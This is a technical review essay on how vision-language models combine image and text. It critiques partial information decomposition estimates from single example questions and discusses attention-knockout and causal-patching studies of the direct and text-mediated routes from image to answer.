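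Gemma's probabilities contradict this account of how it found the answer. With text alone, it gave 0.79 to "onto", which is wrong. The other three options, including "through", shared the remaining 0.21. With the photograph, the probability of "onto" fell to 0.24, and Gemma no longer favoured it. If Gemma had relied on its language prior, it would have answered "onto".

As in the map question, the text favoured a wrong option and the image changed the answer. Xiu and colleagues describe the map question as a case where the image overrode the text and the car question as one where the text was sufficient, but Gemma's predictions don't support that contrast. The preference for "onto" may have been a reaction to the noise that wouldn't appear if Gemma received the question without any image tokens.

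The estimator responds to how concentrated a prediction is, not to which option is correct or preferred, which helps explain the lack of synergy. Gemma's top option had a probability of 0.79 without the photograph, and no option can have had more than 0.76 with it. The photograph therefore changed Gemma's choice without making it more confident in its top option.

The other three models gave option A a low probability with or without the photograph. They didn't start with Gemma's mistake, so the photograph didn't have to correct it.

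### Checking the sums

Four answer options allow at most 2 bits of information on average, but the four parts add up to 2.44 bits for Gemma and 2.23 for Qwen-7B. The sums for Llama (1.28) and Qwen-72B (1.59) are within the limit.

A different unit wouldn't solve the problem. Bits are more plausible than nats, which use natural logarithms and would lower the limit to 1.39. Gemma's $U_2$ alone would exceed that limit, as would its average $U_2$ of 1.864 on the medical benchmark PMC-VQA.

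The appendix doesn't specify whether the values are averages over Reefknot or belong to this one question, and the meaning of the sums depends on which they are. If they are averages, a total of 2.44 bits is impossible and must come from an error or from how the software handles negative values. Estimation error is a realistic possibility, since *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* describes existing PID methods as inaccurate for continuous, high-dimensional inputs. We also couldn't learn anything specific about the car and the window from averages.

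Some evidence supports this reading. The values of $U_2$ for Gemma and Qwen-7B, 1.87 and 0.68, are close to their averages on PMC-VQA, 1.864 and 0.665. Xiu and colleagues classify both PMC-VQA and Reefknot as knowledge-driven tasks. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the two benchmarks have different questions.

Other evidence makes it more likely that the values describe the single question. Xiu and colleagues report that $U_1$ is consistently small across their datasets, but here it is 0.57 for Gemma and 0.60 for Qwen-7B. They also report that $U_2$ is by far the largest part for nearly all models on Reefknot, but in this example Qwen-7B has more synergy than $U_2$. Finally, they present the values as results for two representative examples, next to the predictions for each.

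### Information from a single question

For a single question, the limit of 2 bits doesn't necessarily apply. The information that an input $x$ provides about one particular answer $y$ is called pointwise information:

$$i(x;y) = \log_2\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}$$

Here $p(y)$ is how often the model gives that answer overall, and $p(y\mid x)$ is the answer's probability once we know the input. If a model chooses an option for only 5% of questions, an input that makes the option certain provides 4.32 bits. An input that lowers an option's probability from 0.25 to 0.10 provides −1.32 bits, because someone who relied on that input would be misled. Mutual information is the average of these values and is never negative.

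A total of 2.44 could therefore be legitimate for one question. But the values in the table can't describe pointwise information about the correct answer, "through". The consistency equations of PID make $U_2 - U_1$ equal to the text's information minus the image's, and if we apply them to a single answer, the overall frequency $p(y)$ cancels out:

$$U_2 - U_1 = \log_2\frac{p(y\mid x_2)}{p(y\mid x_1)}$$

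For Gemma, the probability of "through" was at most 0.21 with text alone and exactly 0.25 with the image alone. The difference should be −0.25 or lower, but the values in the appendix give 1.87 − 0.57 = 1.30. Gemma's high $U_2$ is therefore not evidence that the text supported its final answer.

An alternative is to average pointwise information over all four options, weighting each by the probability the model gives it:

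$$\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}$$

This measures how much one prediction differs from the model's usual mix of answers. A confident prediction gets a high value whether or not it is right. If the model gives all four letters equally often across the benchmark, the value is 2 bits minus the prediction's entropy, so it can't exceed 2 bits. In that case, a larger total would have another cause, such as the software replacing negative parts with zero.

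### A possible explanation for the totals

The table supports this explanation, because exactly one of $R$ and $U_1$ is zero in every row. The image-only predictions were uniform, so if the four letters are equally common overall, the image alone carries no information about the answer and $R + U_1$ should be zero. If the estimate of one is positive, the other must be negative by the same amount, and setting the negative value to zero would produce the pattern in the table.

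For Gemma, this would make the original value of $R$ −0.57 and the text's information, $R + U_2$, 1.30 bits. Gemma's text-only prediction puts 0.79 on one option. If the letters are equally common, such a prediction carries between 0.93 and 1.26 bits, depending on how the other 0.21 is divided. The reconstructed value is just above that range, and a slight imbalance between the letters could explain the gap. The printed $U_2$ of 1.87 is much further from the range.

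Applying the same correction to the other models gives the following estimates. The last column is the information in both inputs minus the information in the text alone. Under these assumptions, the image alone contributes nothing, so this difference is also the synergy that an exact decomposition would give.

| Model | Sum of the printed parts | Text alone | Image and text | Gain from adding the image |
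|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 2.44 | 1.30 | at most 1.2 | below 0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 1.28 | 0.95 | 1.07 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.23 | 0.08 | 1.63 | 1.55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.52 | 0.48 |

All the totals are now below 2 bits. Gemma's total comes from its prediction with both inputs, because its synergy of zero may also be a negative value that the software replaced. Information can decrease on a single question if the image makes the model less certain than it was with the text alone.

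The reconstruction assumes that the four letters are equally common and that the software sets negative parts to zero. Uneven letter frequencies could explain some of the positive values of $U_1$ without any negative parts. But if the reconstruction is roughly right, Qwen-7B's text-only prediction was close to a uniform guess, so the claim that every model depended heavily on the text doesn't hold for it. Llama would have got most of its information from the text, with only a small gain from the photograph. On this question, Llama would resemble the large Qwen model more than the two Qwen models resemble each other.

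### What remains of the comparison

The option probabilities are better evidence than the four PID values because they don't depend on the estimator. When noise replaced the image, Gemma favoured a wrong answer to both questions, and the real image changed its choice. None of the other models favoured "onto" on the car question under noise, as Gemma did, so the models respond differently when the image is missing even though they give the same answer when it is present.

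Xiu and colleagues go further and conclude that the models reach the same answer through "entirely different information-processing pathways". The cases don't establish that, since the multiplication rule described above could produce both the apparent fusion and the apparent correction. Gradually blurring the map would be a better test of whether Gemma arbitrates. If it chooses between two separate guesses, its answer should jump from Massachusetts to Vermont once the map becomes too blurry. If it combines the evidence from both inputs, the probabilities should shift gradually.

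## How far single cases support the findings across 26 models

Xiu and colleagues base their main claims on averages over thousands of questions and 26 models, and they use the map and car questions to illustrate what those averages mean.

### The models and the benchmarks

The 26 models belong to 11 families and range from 0.5 billion to 90 billion parameters. They include Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, InternVL2.5, InternVL3, LLaVA-OneVision and Cambrian-1, as well as the older baselines LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Fuyu. All have public weights, which the method requires because the researchers replace a model's input vectors with noise. The newest models are from 2025, and none is among the strongest models of late 2026.

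The models answered questions from MMBench, PMC-VQA, Reefknot and POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether a photograph contains a certain object. Synergy made up a much larger share of the information on MMBench and POPE, while the text's unique information made up a larger share on Reefknot and PMC-VQA. Xiu and colleagues summarise these models' behaviour by calling MMBench and POPE synergy-driven and the other two knowledge-driven. Accuracy was typically 20 to 30% lower on the knowledge-driven pair. Redundancy and the image's unique information were small, although redundancy was noticeable on POPE.

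Fang and colleagues found the same split with 20 models and six benchmarks. Their additions included MMStar, whose designers tried to remove questions that a model can answer without the image. Synergy was high on MMStar, as it should be if $S$ measures dependence on both inputs. This is a stricter test than the original four benchmarks provide, because the reason to expect high synergy came from the benchmark's design and not from earlier PID values.

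### Synergy and accuracy

Xiu and colleagues ranked the 26 models by accuracy and by each PID value to find out which part of the information is associated with good performance. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The last column of the table concerns a separate experiment, in which they removed the image and measured how much accuracy each model lost.

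| Benchmark | $S$ and accuracy | $U_2$ and accuracy | $S$ and accuracy lost without the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.750 | 0.194 | 0.809 |
| POPE | 0.742 | −0.009 | 0.744 |
| Reefknot | 0.357 | 0.313 | 0.459 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.432 | 0.406 | 0.400 |

On MMBench and POPE, models with more synergy ($S$) were clearly more accurate, while $U_2$ had little relation to accuracy. Xiu and colleagues conclude that on the knowledge-driven benchmarks, $U_2$ becomes more predictive and synergy less dominant. $U_2$ is more predictive on those benchmarks than on MMBench and POPE, but $S$ still has a slightly higher correlation with accuracy on both Reefknot and PMC-VQA. The results therefore don't show that language knowledge replaces synergy as the better predictor. On Reefknot, neither correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level. On PMC-VQA both are, but the total information in the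 two inputs has a higher correlation with accuracy (0.559) than either $U_2$ or $S$.

Fang and colleagues report similar figures. On MMMU (university-level questions), PMC-VQA and Reefknot, accuracy correlates with synergy at 0.35 to 0.40 and with the text's unique information at 0.36 to 0.42. With 20 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of these does.

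These samples are small. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval is about 0.51 to 0.88 for the correlation of 0.750 and 0.05 to 0.70 for the correlation of 0.432. The true uncertainty is larger because models from the same family share much of their design and training data, so they aren't independent observations.

Answer format may also inflate the correlations. Because only the first token counted, a model that replies in full sentences can score 0%, well below chance. InstructBLIP and Fuyu tend to reply this way. They probably also give the answer letters little probability, in which case the confidence threshold makes their predictions uniform and their synergy falls to zero. Such a model would come last in both rankings because of how it phrases its answers.

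A few weak models could greatly strengthen the correlation between synergy and accuracy. If three of the 26 models were at the bottom of both rankings, in the same order, removing them would lower the correlation from 0.75 to 0.64 on MMBench, from 0.43 to 0.18 on PMC-VQA and from 0.36 to 0.07 on Reefknot. The MMBench result would still hold, but the results for the knowledge-driven benchmarks might not. Xiu and colleagues left InstructBLIP and Fuyu out of their plot of model families as outliers, but their correlations cover all 26 models.

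### Removing the image

The image-removal experiment is the only intervention in the study that compares models by how many correct answers they lose. It also helps address a weakness of the PID estimates, which is that they depend on how models react to noise. Even with no image, models with high synergy lost the most accuracy, especially on MMBench and POPE, so synergy on those benchmarks is unlikely to be just a reaction to noise.

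However, $S$ and the loss of accuracy agree partly because of how $S$ is defined. When $U_1$ is close to zero, $S$ is roughly the information in the full prediction minus the information in the text-only prediction, so both quantities measure how much changes when the image is missing. A model that uses the image to correct a wrong first guess would also lose accuracy without it, so the experiment can't distinguish correction from fusion.

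Xiu and colleagues describe the links between PID values, accuracy and image removal as associations, and don't claim causal mechanisms. They also list as limits that their probes are approximate and that they tested only multiple-choice questions. A model might use an image differently when it writes a description than when it answers a multiple-choice question.

### Two groups of model families

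Xiu and colleagues took each family's median $S$ and median $U_2$ across model sizes. The Qwen and InternVL families, which they call fusion-centric, had relatively high $S$ and lower $U_2$. Gemma 3 and Cambrian, which they call language-centric, showed the opposite pattern. The families kept similar relative positions on both kinds of benchmark, so the researchers treat the preference for fusion or language as a stable property of a family.

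The values for individual models fit the two labels less neatly. In the robustness test described earlier, Cambrian-34B's synergy on MMBench was about halfway between that of Gemma3-4B and that of the two Qwen2.5-VL models. On PMC-VQA, Cambrian-34B had less unique text information than Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which is labeled fusion-centric, and only Gemma was far from the rest. Fang and colleagues found the same tendencies in these families but report that they vary continuously and don't form a strict dichotomy, so the labels are better understood as ends of a scale.

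A training experiment by Fang and colleagues provides some evidence that the differences matter. They fine-tuned three models on MMBench questions, giving extra weight to questions where the image and text together seemed to offer more than the model was using. Compared with equal weights, this raised MMStar accuracy from 62.0% to 64.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 60.0% to 61.5% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, but lowered it from 56.2% to 54.3% for Gemma3-12B. Gemma was the only one of the three with low synergy, so another of its properties could explain the different result.

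One result from the same experiment fits poorly with the claim that synergy measures how well a model uses images. After training with equal weights, Gemma's synergy on MMStar was 0.20 and LLaVA-OneVision's was 1.00, yet Gemma's accuracy was less than four percentage points lower. If MMStar's designers succeeded in removing questions that models can answer from the text alone, Gemma must be getting a lot of information from the images. The estimator may be missing some of this, which could happen when an image corrects a confident guess.

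### Larger models

Xiu and colleagues also compared sizes within five families. The next table gives the changes, in percentage points, on the synergy-driven benchmarks.

| Step (billions of parameters) | Accuracy | Share of $S$ | Share of $U_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, 0.5 to 7 | +11.9 | +11.9 | −6.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 7 to 72 | +3.1 | +14.8 | −9.7 |
| Qwen2-VL, 2 to 7 | +5.7 | +0.6 | +8.4 |
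| Qwen2-VL, 7 to 72 | −3.9 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 to 7 | +1.3 | −6.3 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 to 72 | +2.5 | +5.5 | +2.5 |
| InternVL2.5, 2 to 8 | +7.3 | +36.8 | −55.6 |
| InternVL2.5, 8 to 78 | +3.6 | +10.6 | +3.8 |
| InternVL3, 2 to 8 | +2.7 | +2.5 | −6.2 |
| InternVL3, 8 to 78 | +6.4 | +4.6 | −10.3 |

The researchers conclude that larger models benefit more from stronger fusion than from stronger language priors. The rank correlations with the change in accuracy across the ten steps support this, at about 0.65 for synergy and −0.42 for $U_2$. But Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen2-VL are clear exceptions. Qwen2.5-VL became slightly more accurate between 3 and 7 billion parameters while its share of synergy fell. Qwen2-VL gained 5.7 points of accuracy in its first step with almost no change in synergy, then lost 3.9 points in its second. The table includes neither Gemma nor Cambrian, so the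 conclusion applies only to families that already had high synergy.

### Layer by layer

To find where synergy arises inside a model, Xiu and colleagues used the logit lens to read off a prediction at every layer and calculated PID values from each one. They chose six models from the InternVL3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5 families but left out Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B because the lens gave no meaningful predictions at their middle layers.

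In the remaining models, all four parts were near zero in the early layers. Synergy appeared in the middle-to-late layers, often weakened, and then rose sharply at the last layer. $U_2$ grew until the second-to-last layer and then dropped, except in InternVL3-2B, where it didn't drop. Xiu and colleagues interpret this pattern as language-based representations building up gradually, followed by decisive fusion in the final layer.

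The lens could produce some of this pattern. During training, the output matrix receives hidden states only from the last layer. Earlier layers may hold the same information in a form that the matrix can't convert into answer letters. If the letters get little probability at those layers, the confidence threshold makes the predictions uniform, and all four parts become zero even if the model has already combined the image with the question. The sudden change at the last layer may then be partly a change in how the information is represented.

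The layer-wise results also can't explain the map and car questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was the only one of the four case-study models in the layer-wise analysis, and it was one of the two that the researchers left out.

### During training

Xiu and colleagues repeated the training of LLaVA-1.5 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and measured four checkpoints in each of its two stages. The first stage trains only the projector, and both synergy ($S$) and $U_2$ stayed low. The second stage, visual instruction tuning, also trains the language model to follow instructions about images, and both values rose strongly. Synergy became the largest part in the smaller model and $U_2$ in the larger one.

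The researchers conclude that models learn fusion mainly during instruction tuning. However, the language model's weights were frozen in the first stage, so the near-zero $U_2$ there can't mean that its knowledge of language was missing. The model may instead have given the answer letters too little probability to pass the threshold. If so, the rise in the second stage partly reflects learning to answer in the required format, and the timing of fusion is less certain than it appears from the curves.

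### What a single question can establish

One case is enough to show that something can happen. On the car question, Gemma favoured a wrong option when noise replaced the photograph, but not when the photograph was present. The example shows this more clearly than any average could. Looking at single questions also gave Xiu and colleagues the idea that Gemma arbitrates between two guesses, which experimenters can now test.

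Single cases are also useful for exposing faulty measurements. The four parts for Gemma on the car question add up to more than 2 bits, which prompted the earlier doubts about negative values. An average over the 538 test questions in Reefknot could have hidden the problem. But an odd result doesn't show which part of an analysis is wrong. For example, in a dispute over experiments that alter part of a hidden state, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the illusions the critics had reported came from the critics' own training and evaluation methods.

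A single question can't show how common a pattern is. If a researcher drew one question at random and found the pattern, the 95% interval for its frequency would run from 2.5% to 100%. Gemma favoured a wrong option under noise in both published cases, which would raise the lower limit only to 16%. These limits hold only if the questions were drawn at random, and Xiu and colleagues don't describe a random draw.

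The cases also don't confirm the averages independently, because both come from the same models and the same estimator. If Gemma became overconfident whenever it received a noise image, its $U_2$ would rise both on the car question and on average across Reefknot, and the two would agree because of that shared error. The agreement with Fang and colleagues has the same weakness. They used the same estimator and replaced inputs with noise in the same way, so the agreement is evidence against programming mistakes but not against a flaw in the method.

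A question's values also depend on the other questions in its batch, because the estimator pairs each image with every text in the batch. Fang and colleagues therefore averaged each question's values over 50 random batches. They also compared two ways of assigning synergy to single questions, one that starts from the image and one that starts from the text. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.87, which is good enough for sorting thousands of questions, but a particular question's rank can still differ between them.

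### How the two questions were chosen

Xiu and colleagues call the map and the car "representative examples". They picked the four models to cover both strategies and different sizes. They took one question from each kind of benchmark but do not say how they chose these particular questions.

Political scientists often have to generalise from a few countries, so they have studied this problem. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, define a typical case as one that lies close to what a general relationship predicts. Here, a question is typical if a model's profile on it resembles the model's average profile on that benchmark. The car question is probably not typical for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose synergy on it was unusually high for Reefknot.

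The selection is closer to what Seawright and Gerring call diverse cases, which cover the range of variation in a population. They think this method probably has a better claim to being representative than any other small sample. But it doesn't preserve the population's proportions, and each case should be typical of its subgroup. One map question and one car question can represent the two kinds of benchmark only if each resembles most questions in its kind of benchmark.

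Seawright and Gerring advise against selecting cases at random when the sample is very small. They simulated a variable that ranges from 0 to 1 with a mean of 0.5 and drew 500 random samples of five cases each. The sample means had a standard deviation of 0.128, compared with 0.009 for samples of a thousand. The simulations in *A Careful Look at Modern Case Selection Methods* partly contradict this advice. In them, random, diverse and influential cases (those that strongly affect the overall result) generally did better than other common choices. The disagreement matters less for benchmarks than for countries, because researchers can easily examine hundreds of questions.

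### When examples look convincing

Research on language models shows that selected examples can mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the meaning of single neurons in BERT, an early language model, by collecting the ten sentences that activated each neuron most. For one neuron, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, the same neuron seemed to respond to historical events or to dates at the start of a sentence, and in novels the pattern was different again.

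Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of sentences without knowing whether a set contained a neuron's top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons but in only 14% of the random sets, so the patterns weren't imaginary. But they changed with the dataset, and neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Arbitrary directions in the model's vector space produced patterns about as often as neurons did, at 82%. A coherent set of examples was therefore poor evidence that a neuron had one particular meaning.

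Xiu and colleagues didn't necessarily pick the questions with the most extreme profiles, so the comparison isn't exact. But an interpretation still needs to be tested on other data. The claim that Gemma relies on its language prior seemed right for the car question because it matched the family's average profile, even though the option probabilities suggested the opposite.

### Counterexamples and counts

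Xiu and colleagues write that language-centric models "default to their strong language priors". If this means that they always do so, the car question refutes it, because Gemma abandoned the option it favoured without the photograph. If it means that they tend to do so, one exception doesn't refute it. Evidence against the tendency would have to come from many questions or models, for example high synergy on several benchmarks in a new Gemma model.

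Counting how often each model corrects a wrong first guess would be more informative than further examples. Xiu and colleagues could do this without the PID estimator, because they already have three predictions for every question, including more than 4,300 in MMBench. For each correct answer, they could check whether the model had favoured a different option when noise replaced the image. If the rate were 40% for Gemma and 35% for Qwen2.5-VL, the contrast on the map question would mostly reflect the choice of question. Rates of 40% and 5% would suggest a real difference between the models.

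Some tests take more work, such as checking by hand whether a blurred picture still contains enough detail to answer the question. A random sample of 100 questions would be enough for a rough estimate. If 30 showed a pattern, the 95% interval would be about 21% to 40%. Researchers should set the selection rule and the prediction before they look at any profiles, and should include questions that some models get wrong. Questions all four models answer correctly are probably easier than average and may need less correction from the image.

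## Two paths from image to answer inside one model

PID values and option probabilities describe a model by its inputs and outputs. To trace how information travels from input to output, researchers change the network while it runs. Their experiments suggest that one model can use both a direct path from the image tokens to the last token and a text-mediated path through the question's tokens.

### Blocking attention

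In an attention knockout, the experimenter runs a model on an image and a question, records the answer, and repeats the run with a changed attention mask. Let $B$ be the set of blocked pairs, where $(i,j)$ means that token $i$ may not attend to token $j$. The new mask is

$$\hat M_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } (i,j) \in B \\ M_{ij} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To block the direct path, the experimenter chooses a $B$ that pairs the last token with every image token. The experimenter can block the text-mediated path at either of its two steps, by cutting off the question tokens' access to the image tokens or the last token's access to the question tokens.

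When a knockout blocks attention to some tokens, the remaining weights grow because they must still add up to one. Suppose the last token gives 0.2 of its attention to the image, 0.5 to the question and 0.3 to other tokens. With the image blocked, the question gets 0.625 and the other tokens get 0.375. Both the loss of the image and the larger weights on the other tokens can affect the answer.

The result also depends on which layers are blocked. If the question tokens pick up the colour of a banana at layer 5, a block that starts at layer 10 comes too late to stop them. If the block covers only layers 10 to 18, the last token can still attend to the image at layer 19. A small effect from blocking a path in a narrow window of layers is therefore weak evidence that the path is unimportant.

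### Replacing hidden states

Causal patching changes the hidden states of some tokens and leaves every connection in place. It requires two pictures that have different correct answers to the same question, such as a photograph of a cup to the left of a plate and its mirror image. The experimenter first runs the model on the mirror image and saves the hidden states. The experimenter then runs the model on the original photograph and, at a chosen layer, replaces the hidden states of one group of tokens with the saved ones. The remaining layers run as usual. If the answer changes from "left" to "right", the replaced states carried the information that determined it.

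Salazar and colleagues measure the size of the change with a restoration score. It compares the probability of the other picture's correct answer in three runs: $p_{\text{orig}}$ with the original picture, $p_{\text{other}}$ with the other picture, and $p_{\text{patch}}$ with the original picture after patching. The score is

$$\text{restoration} = \frac{p_{\text{patch}} - p_{\text{orig}}}{p_{\text{other}} - p_{\text{orig}}}$$

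Suppose the model gives "right" a probability of 0.04 for the original photograph and 0.94 for the mirror image. If patching raises the probability to 0.76, the score is (0.76 − 0.04) / (0.94 − 0.04), or 0.80. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means the model responded as if it had received the other picture. The researchers limit the score to this range and use only pairs in which the model answers both pictures correctly.

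Repeating the experiment at each layer shows when information moves. On the text-mediated path, patching the image tokens works in early layers but fails once the relevant information has moved to the question tokens. Patching the question tokens starts to work at about the same depth. On the direct path, patching the image tokens works until the information moves to the last token, and patching the question tokens has no effect.

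### Used, necessary or sufficient

A path is used if the answer depends on the information it carries in a normal run. It is necessary if the model fails without it, and sufficient if it can support the correct answer alone. Someone who takes the train to work every day but also owns a car uses the train without needing it, and the car is sufficient even though they don't use it.

Knockouts test whether a path is necessary. Patching with a second real picture comes closest to testing whether the model uses the path, because the model keeps all its connections and receives ordinary images. Salazar and colleagues test whether the text-mediated path is sufficient by replacing the picture with noise and inserting question-token states from a run on the real picture.

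Without these distinctions, two groups that experimented on the same family of models reached conclusions that seemed to conflict.

### Opposite conclusions about LLaVA

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) put 100 questions such as "What is on the bed?" to LLaVA-1.5. They started the reply with "It is a", so that the next word would name the object. They then stopped the last token from attending to the image tokens covering the object and those next to them. Blocking this attention in about ten layers at a time had the largest effect in the middle-to-late layers, where performance fell to 82% of its normal level. Blocking it in all layers reduced performance to 67%. They concluded that the model extracts information about the object directly from the image tokens.

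However, the same study suggests that the direct path wasn't the only one. Neo and colleagues also replaced the object's tokens and their neighbours with an average vector before the language model processed them, which made 87% of the correct answers wrong. Blocking the last token's access to the same image tokens reduced performance by only a third. Much of the information must therefore have reached the last token through other tokens. The question's tokens are an obvious candidate, but the researchers never blocked those tokens' access to the image.

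Zhang and colleagues blocked attention from the question tokens to the image in four LLaVA models, using six types of question about everyday photographs. They blocked it in nine layers at a time and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, blocking it in the first few layers lowered this probability by about 60% on average, and blocking it around layer 10 caused a second, smaller drop. The first drop came mostly from blocking attention to parts of the picture without the relevant objects, and the second from blocking attention to the objects themselves. The researchers infer that the question tokens first receive general information about the picture and then the details relevant to the question.

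Blocking the last token's access to the question lowered the probability by up to 30%, while blocking its access to the image usually changed almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues concluded that visual information reaches the answer through the question's tokens.

These percentages are hard to compare with the results of Neo and colleagues. A 60% fall takes a probability from 0.90 to 0.36, which may still be the highest of any word, so accuracy could stay the same. A nine-layer window also leaves 31 of the larger model's 40 layers untouched, so the last token could have taken information from the image in those layers.

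The two studies also asked different kinds of questions. Neo and colleagues asked for the name of an object. Three of Zhang and colleagues' six question types stated the possible answers, as in "wood or metal?", and several required comparing objects. The only type with a slight effect on the direct path asked open questions, such as which part of the image a dog was in. Another open type, which asked what two objects had in common, showed no such effect, so question format can't be the whole explanation.

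### Which path Qwen3-VL uses

Salazar and colleagues addressed the disagreement with patching, mainly on the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. The three tasks were recognising an object, stating its position relative to another object (relations), and stating its position in the picture (localisation). For each task they drew 400 pictures of coloured shapes on a white background, and they also used photographs and other more complex images. The prompt asked for a one-word answer and listed no options.

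They first replaced the hidden states of all the question's tokens at every layer, so that the question tokens held information about one picture and the image tokens held information about another. The answer then showed whether the last token got its information from the question tokens or the image tokens.

With the simple shapes, the answer followed the text tokens in 0% of recognition pairs, 98% of relation pairs and 0% of localisation pairs. With the natural images, the figures were 3.3%, 91.4% and 89.9%. Qwen3-VL therefore used the direct path for recognition and the text-mediated path for relations. For localisation, it used the direct path with simple shapes and mostly the text-mediated path with natural images.

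The layer-by-layer scores are consistent with this. For relations, the decisive information was in the image tokens at first, moved to the text tokens in the middle layers, and ended up in the last token. For recognition, patching the text tokens had no effect at any layer.

Token order may explain part of the pattern, because the image tokens can't attend to a question that comes after them. To answer where a cup is in relation to a plate, the model has to find both objects, and the tokens for "cup" and "plate" are natural places to store their positions. A picture of a single shape on a white background requires no search. Salazar and colleagues similarly suggest that photographs favour the text-mediated path for localisation because the model must first find the object among others.

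This account doesn't fit the results for photographic recognition. Most of those questions asked what a person was holding, which also requires a search, yet the model used the direct path for nearly all of them. That result comes from only 61 pairs, compared with 959 for relations and 1,770 for localisation.

The dominant path for each task was otherwise stable. It stayed the same in the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, although the share of synthetic relation answers that followed the text dropped to 79.5% in the 8-billion version. Paraphrasing the questions didn't change it either. LLaVA-1.5 showed a broadly similar pattern, except on localisation.

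Newer models show a similar shift away from the image tokens. In *From Perception to Integration*, Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026) patched the image tokens of two Qwen3.5 and two Gemma-4 models with states from a picture that had a different answer. As a control, they used states from a different picture with the same answer. In early and middle layers, the different-answer states pushed the scores towards their own answer more often than the control did, but they did so less consistently at the last layer tested. In some late layers, a simple classifier could still read the correct answer from the image tokens even though patching them had no consistent effect, so image tokens can evidently hold information that no longer affects the answer.

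### Listing the possible answers

The prompt can change the path without making the task harder. Salazar and colleagues repeated the recognition task with an instruction to answer only with "circle", "square", "star" or "triangle". Patching the text tokens had no effect with the open prompt, but with the list, patching them in the middle layers changed many answers to the other picture's shape. Accuracy on the synthetic pictures was 100% with both prompts. On photographs it was 97.9% with the open prompt and 100% with the list.

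The list of options gives the model new places to store visual information. In the open prompt, no text token names a candidate, so the last token can take the shape from the image tokens and output its name. With the list, the token for "star" comes after the image and can attend to it. That token could store whether the image contains a star, and the last token would then only have to find the matching option. The patching results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because Salazar and colleagues patched all the text tokens together instead of patching each option separately.

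Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Language*, tested the options separately from the rest of the prompt in a video task. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B two Italian descriptions of a video that differed in one critical detail, and compared the probabilities the models gave the full sentences. They then blocked one part of the prompt from attending to the video. Blocking the options usually had the largest effect. On spatial details, blocking the first option changed 17.6% of Qwen2.5-VL's choices and blocking the second changed 15.0%, compared with 8.2% for the instruction. The instruction was only "Choose the correct description", so it contained little to match with the video.

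Blocking the instruction and both options from attending to the video lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on spatial details by almost 12 percentage points, from 67% to about 55%. The model scored 54% without any video, so nearly all the benefit of the video disappeared, even though the answer tokens could still attend to it. Blocking only the answer tokens lowered accuracy by 0.4 points.

These results matter for multiple-choice studies because listing the options may cause part of the text mediation that the experiment then detects. The same model might use the direct path if asked the question without options, and the change wouldn't show in its accuracy. PID profiles have this limitation too, since the estimator requires a fixed set of answers.

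Still, not every multiple-choice question may work this way. For relations and localisation, listing the options didn't change Qwen3-VL's dominant path. Salazar and colleagues also asked the model to answer with one of the listed words, whereas the map and car questions asked for a letter. To choose a letter, the model has to read the options, but the last token could take the visual information directly from the image and use the text only to find the letter.

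### A fallback when the direct path is blocked

Salazar and colleagues then tested whether Qwen3-VL needed the paths it used. The next table compares the dominant path identified by patching with the results of the other interventions. The two middle columns show changes in accuracy in percentage points. For the last column, the researchers gave the model a noise image and inserted the text tokens' hidden states from a run on the real image.

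| Task | Path used | Direct path blocked | Question tokens can't read the image | Accuracy with noise and patched text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, synthetic | Direct | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0% |
| Relations, synthetic | Text-mediated | 0.0 | −10.5 | 100.0% |
| Localisation, synthetic | Direct | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0% |
| Recognition, natural | Direct | +1.4 | −2.7 | 81.9% |
| Relations, natural | Text-mediated | −1.5 | −34.9 | 94.9% |
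| Localisation, natural | Text-mediated | +3.6 | −18.3 | 95.8% |

Blocking the direct path had little effect, even in the tasks that normally use it. The largest loss was 9.6 points, on one of the five sets of relation questions with natural images. With the noise image, the text states alone recovered at least 81.9% of the answers in every task. For natural recognition, this figure rose to 91.7% when the researchers used a plain black or white image instead, so the noise probably caused some of the errors.

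The question tokens therefore contain the identity of an object even when the model normally ignores it there. When the image tokens represent a circle and the question tokens represent a star, Qwen3-VL answers "circle", but it answers "star" if the image tokens are replaced with noise. The text-mediated path is a fallback that affects the answer when the direct path provides no useful information.

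This is why a knockout can reveal what a model could do rather than what it normally does. In synthetic recognition, accuracy stays at 100% when the last token can't attend to the image, and also when the question tokens can't. The first result alone might suggest that the model takes the shape from the question tokens, but together the results show that neither path is necessary, so they can't identify the one in use. Patching can, because both paths remain available and carry different answers.

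Knockouts are more informative when accuracy falls. Accuracy on natural relations fell by 34.9 points, so the direct path couldn't fully replace the text-mediated one. The model still answered about half of these questions correctly, compared with 26.4% without an image, so some visual information must have reached the last token another way.

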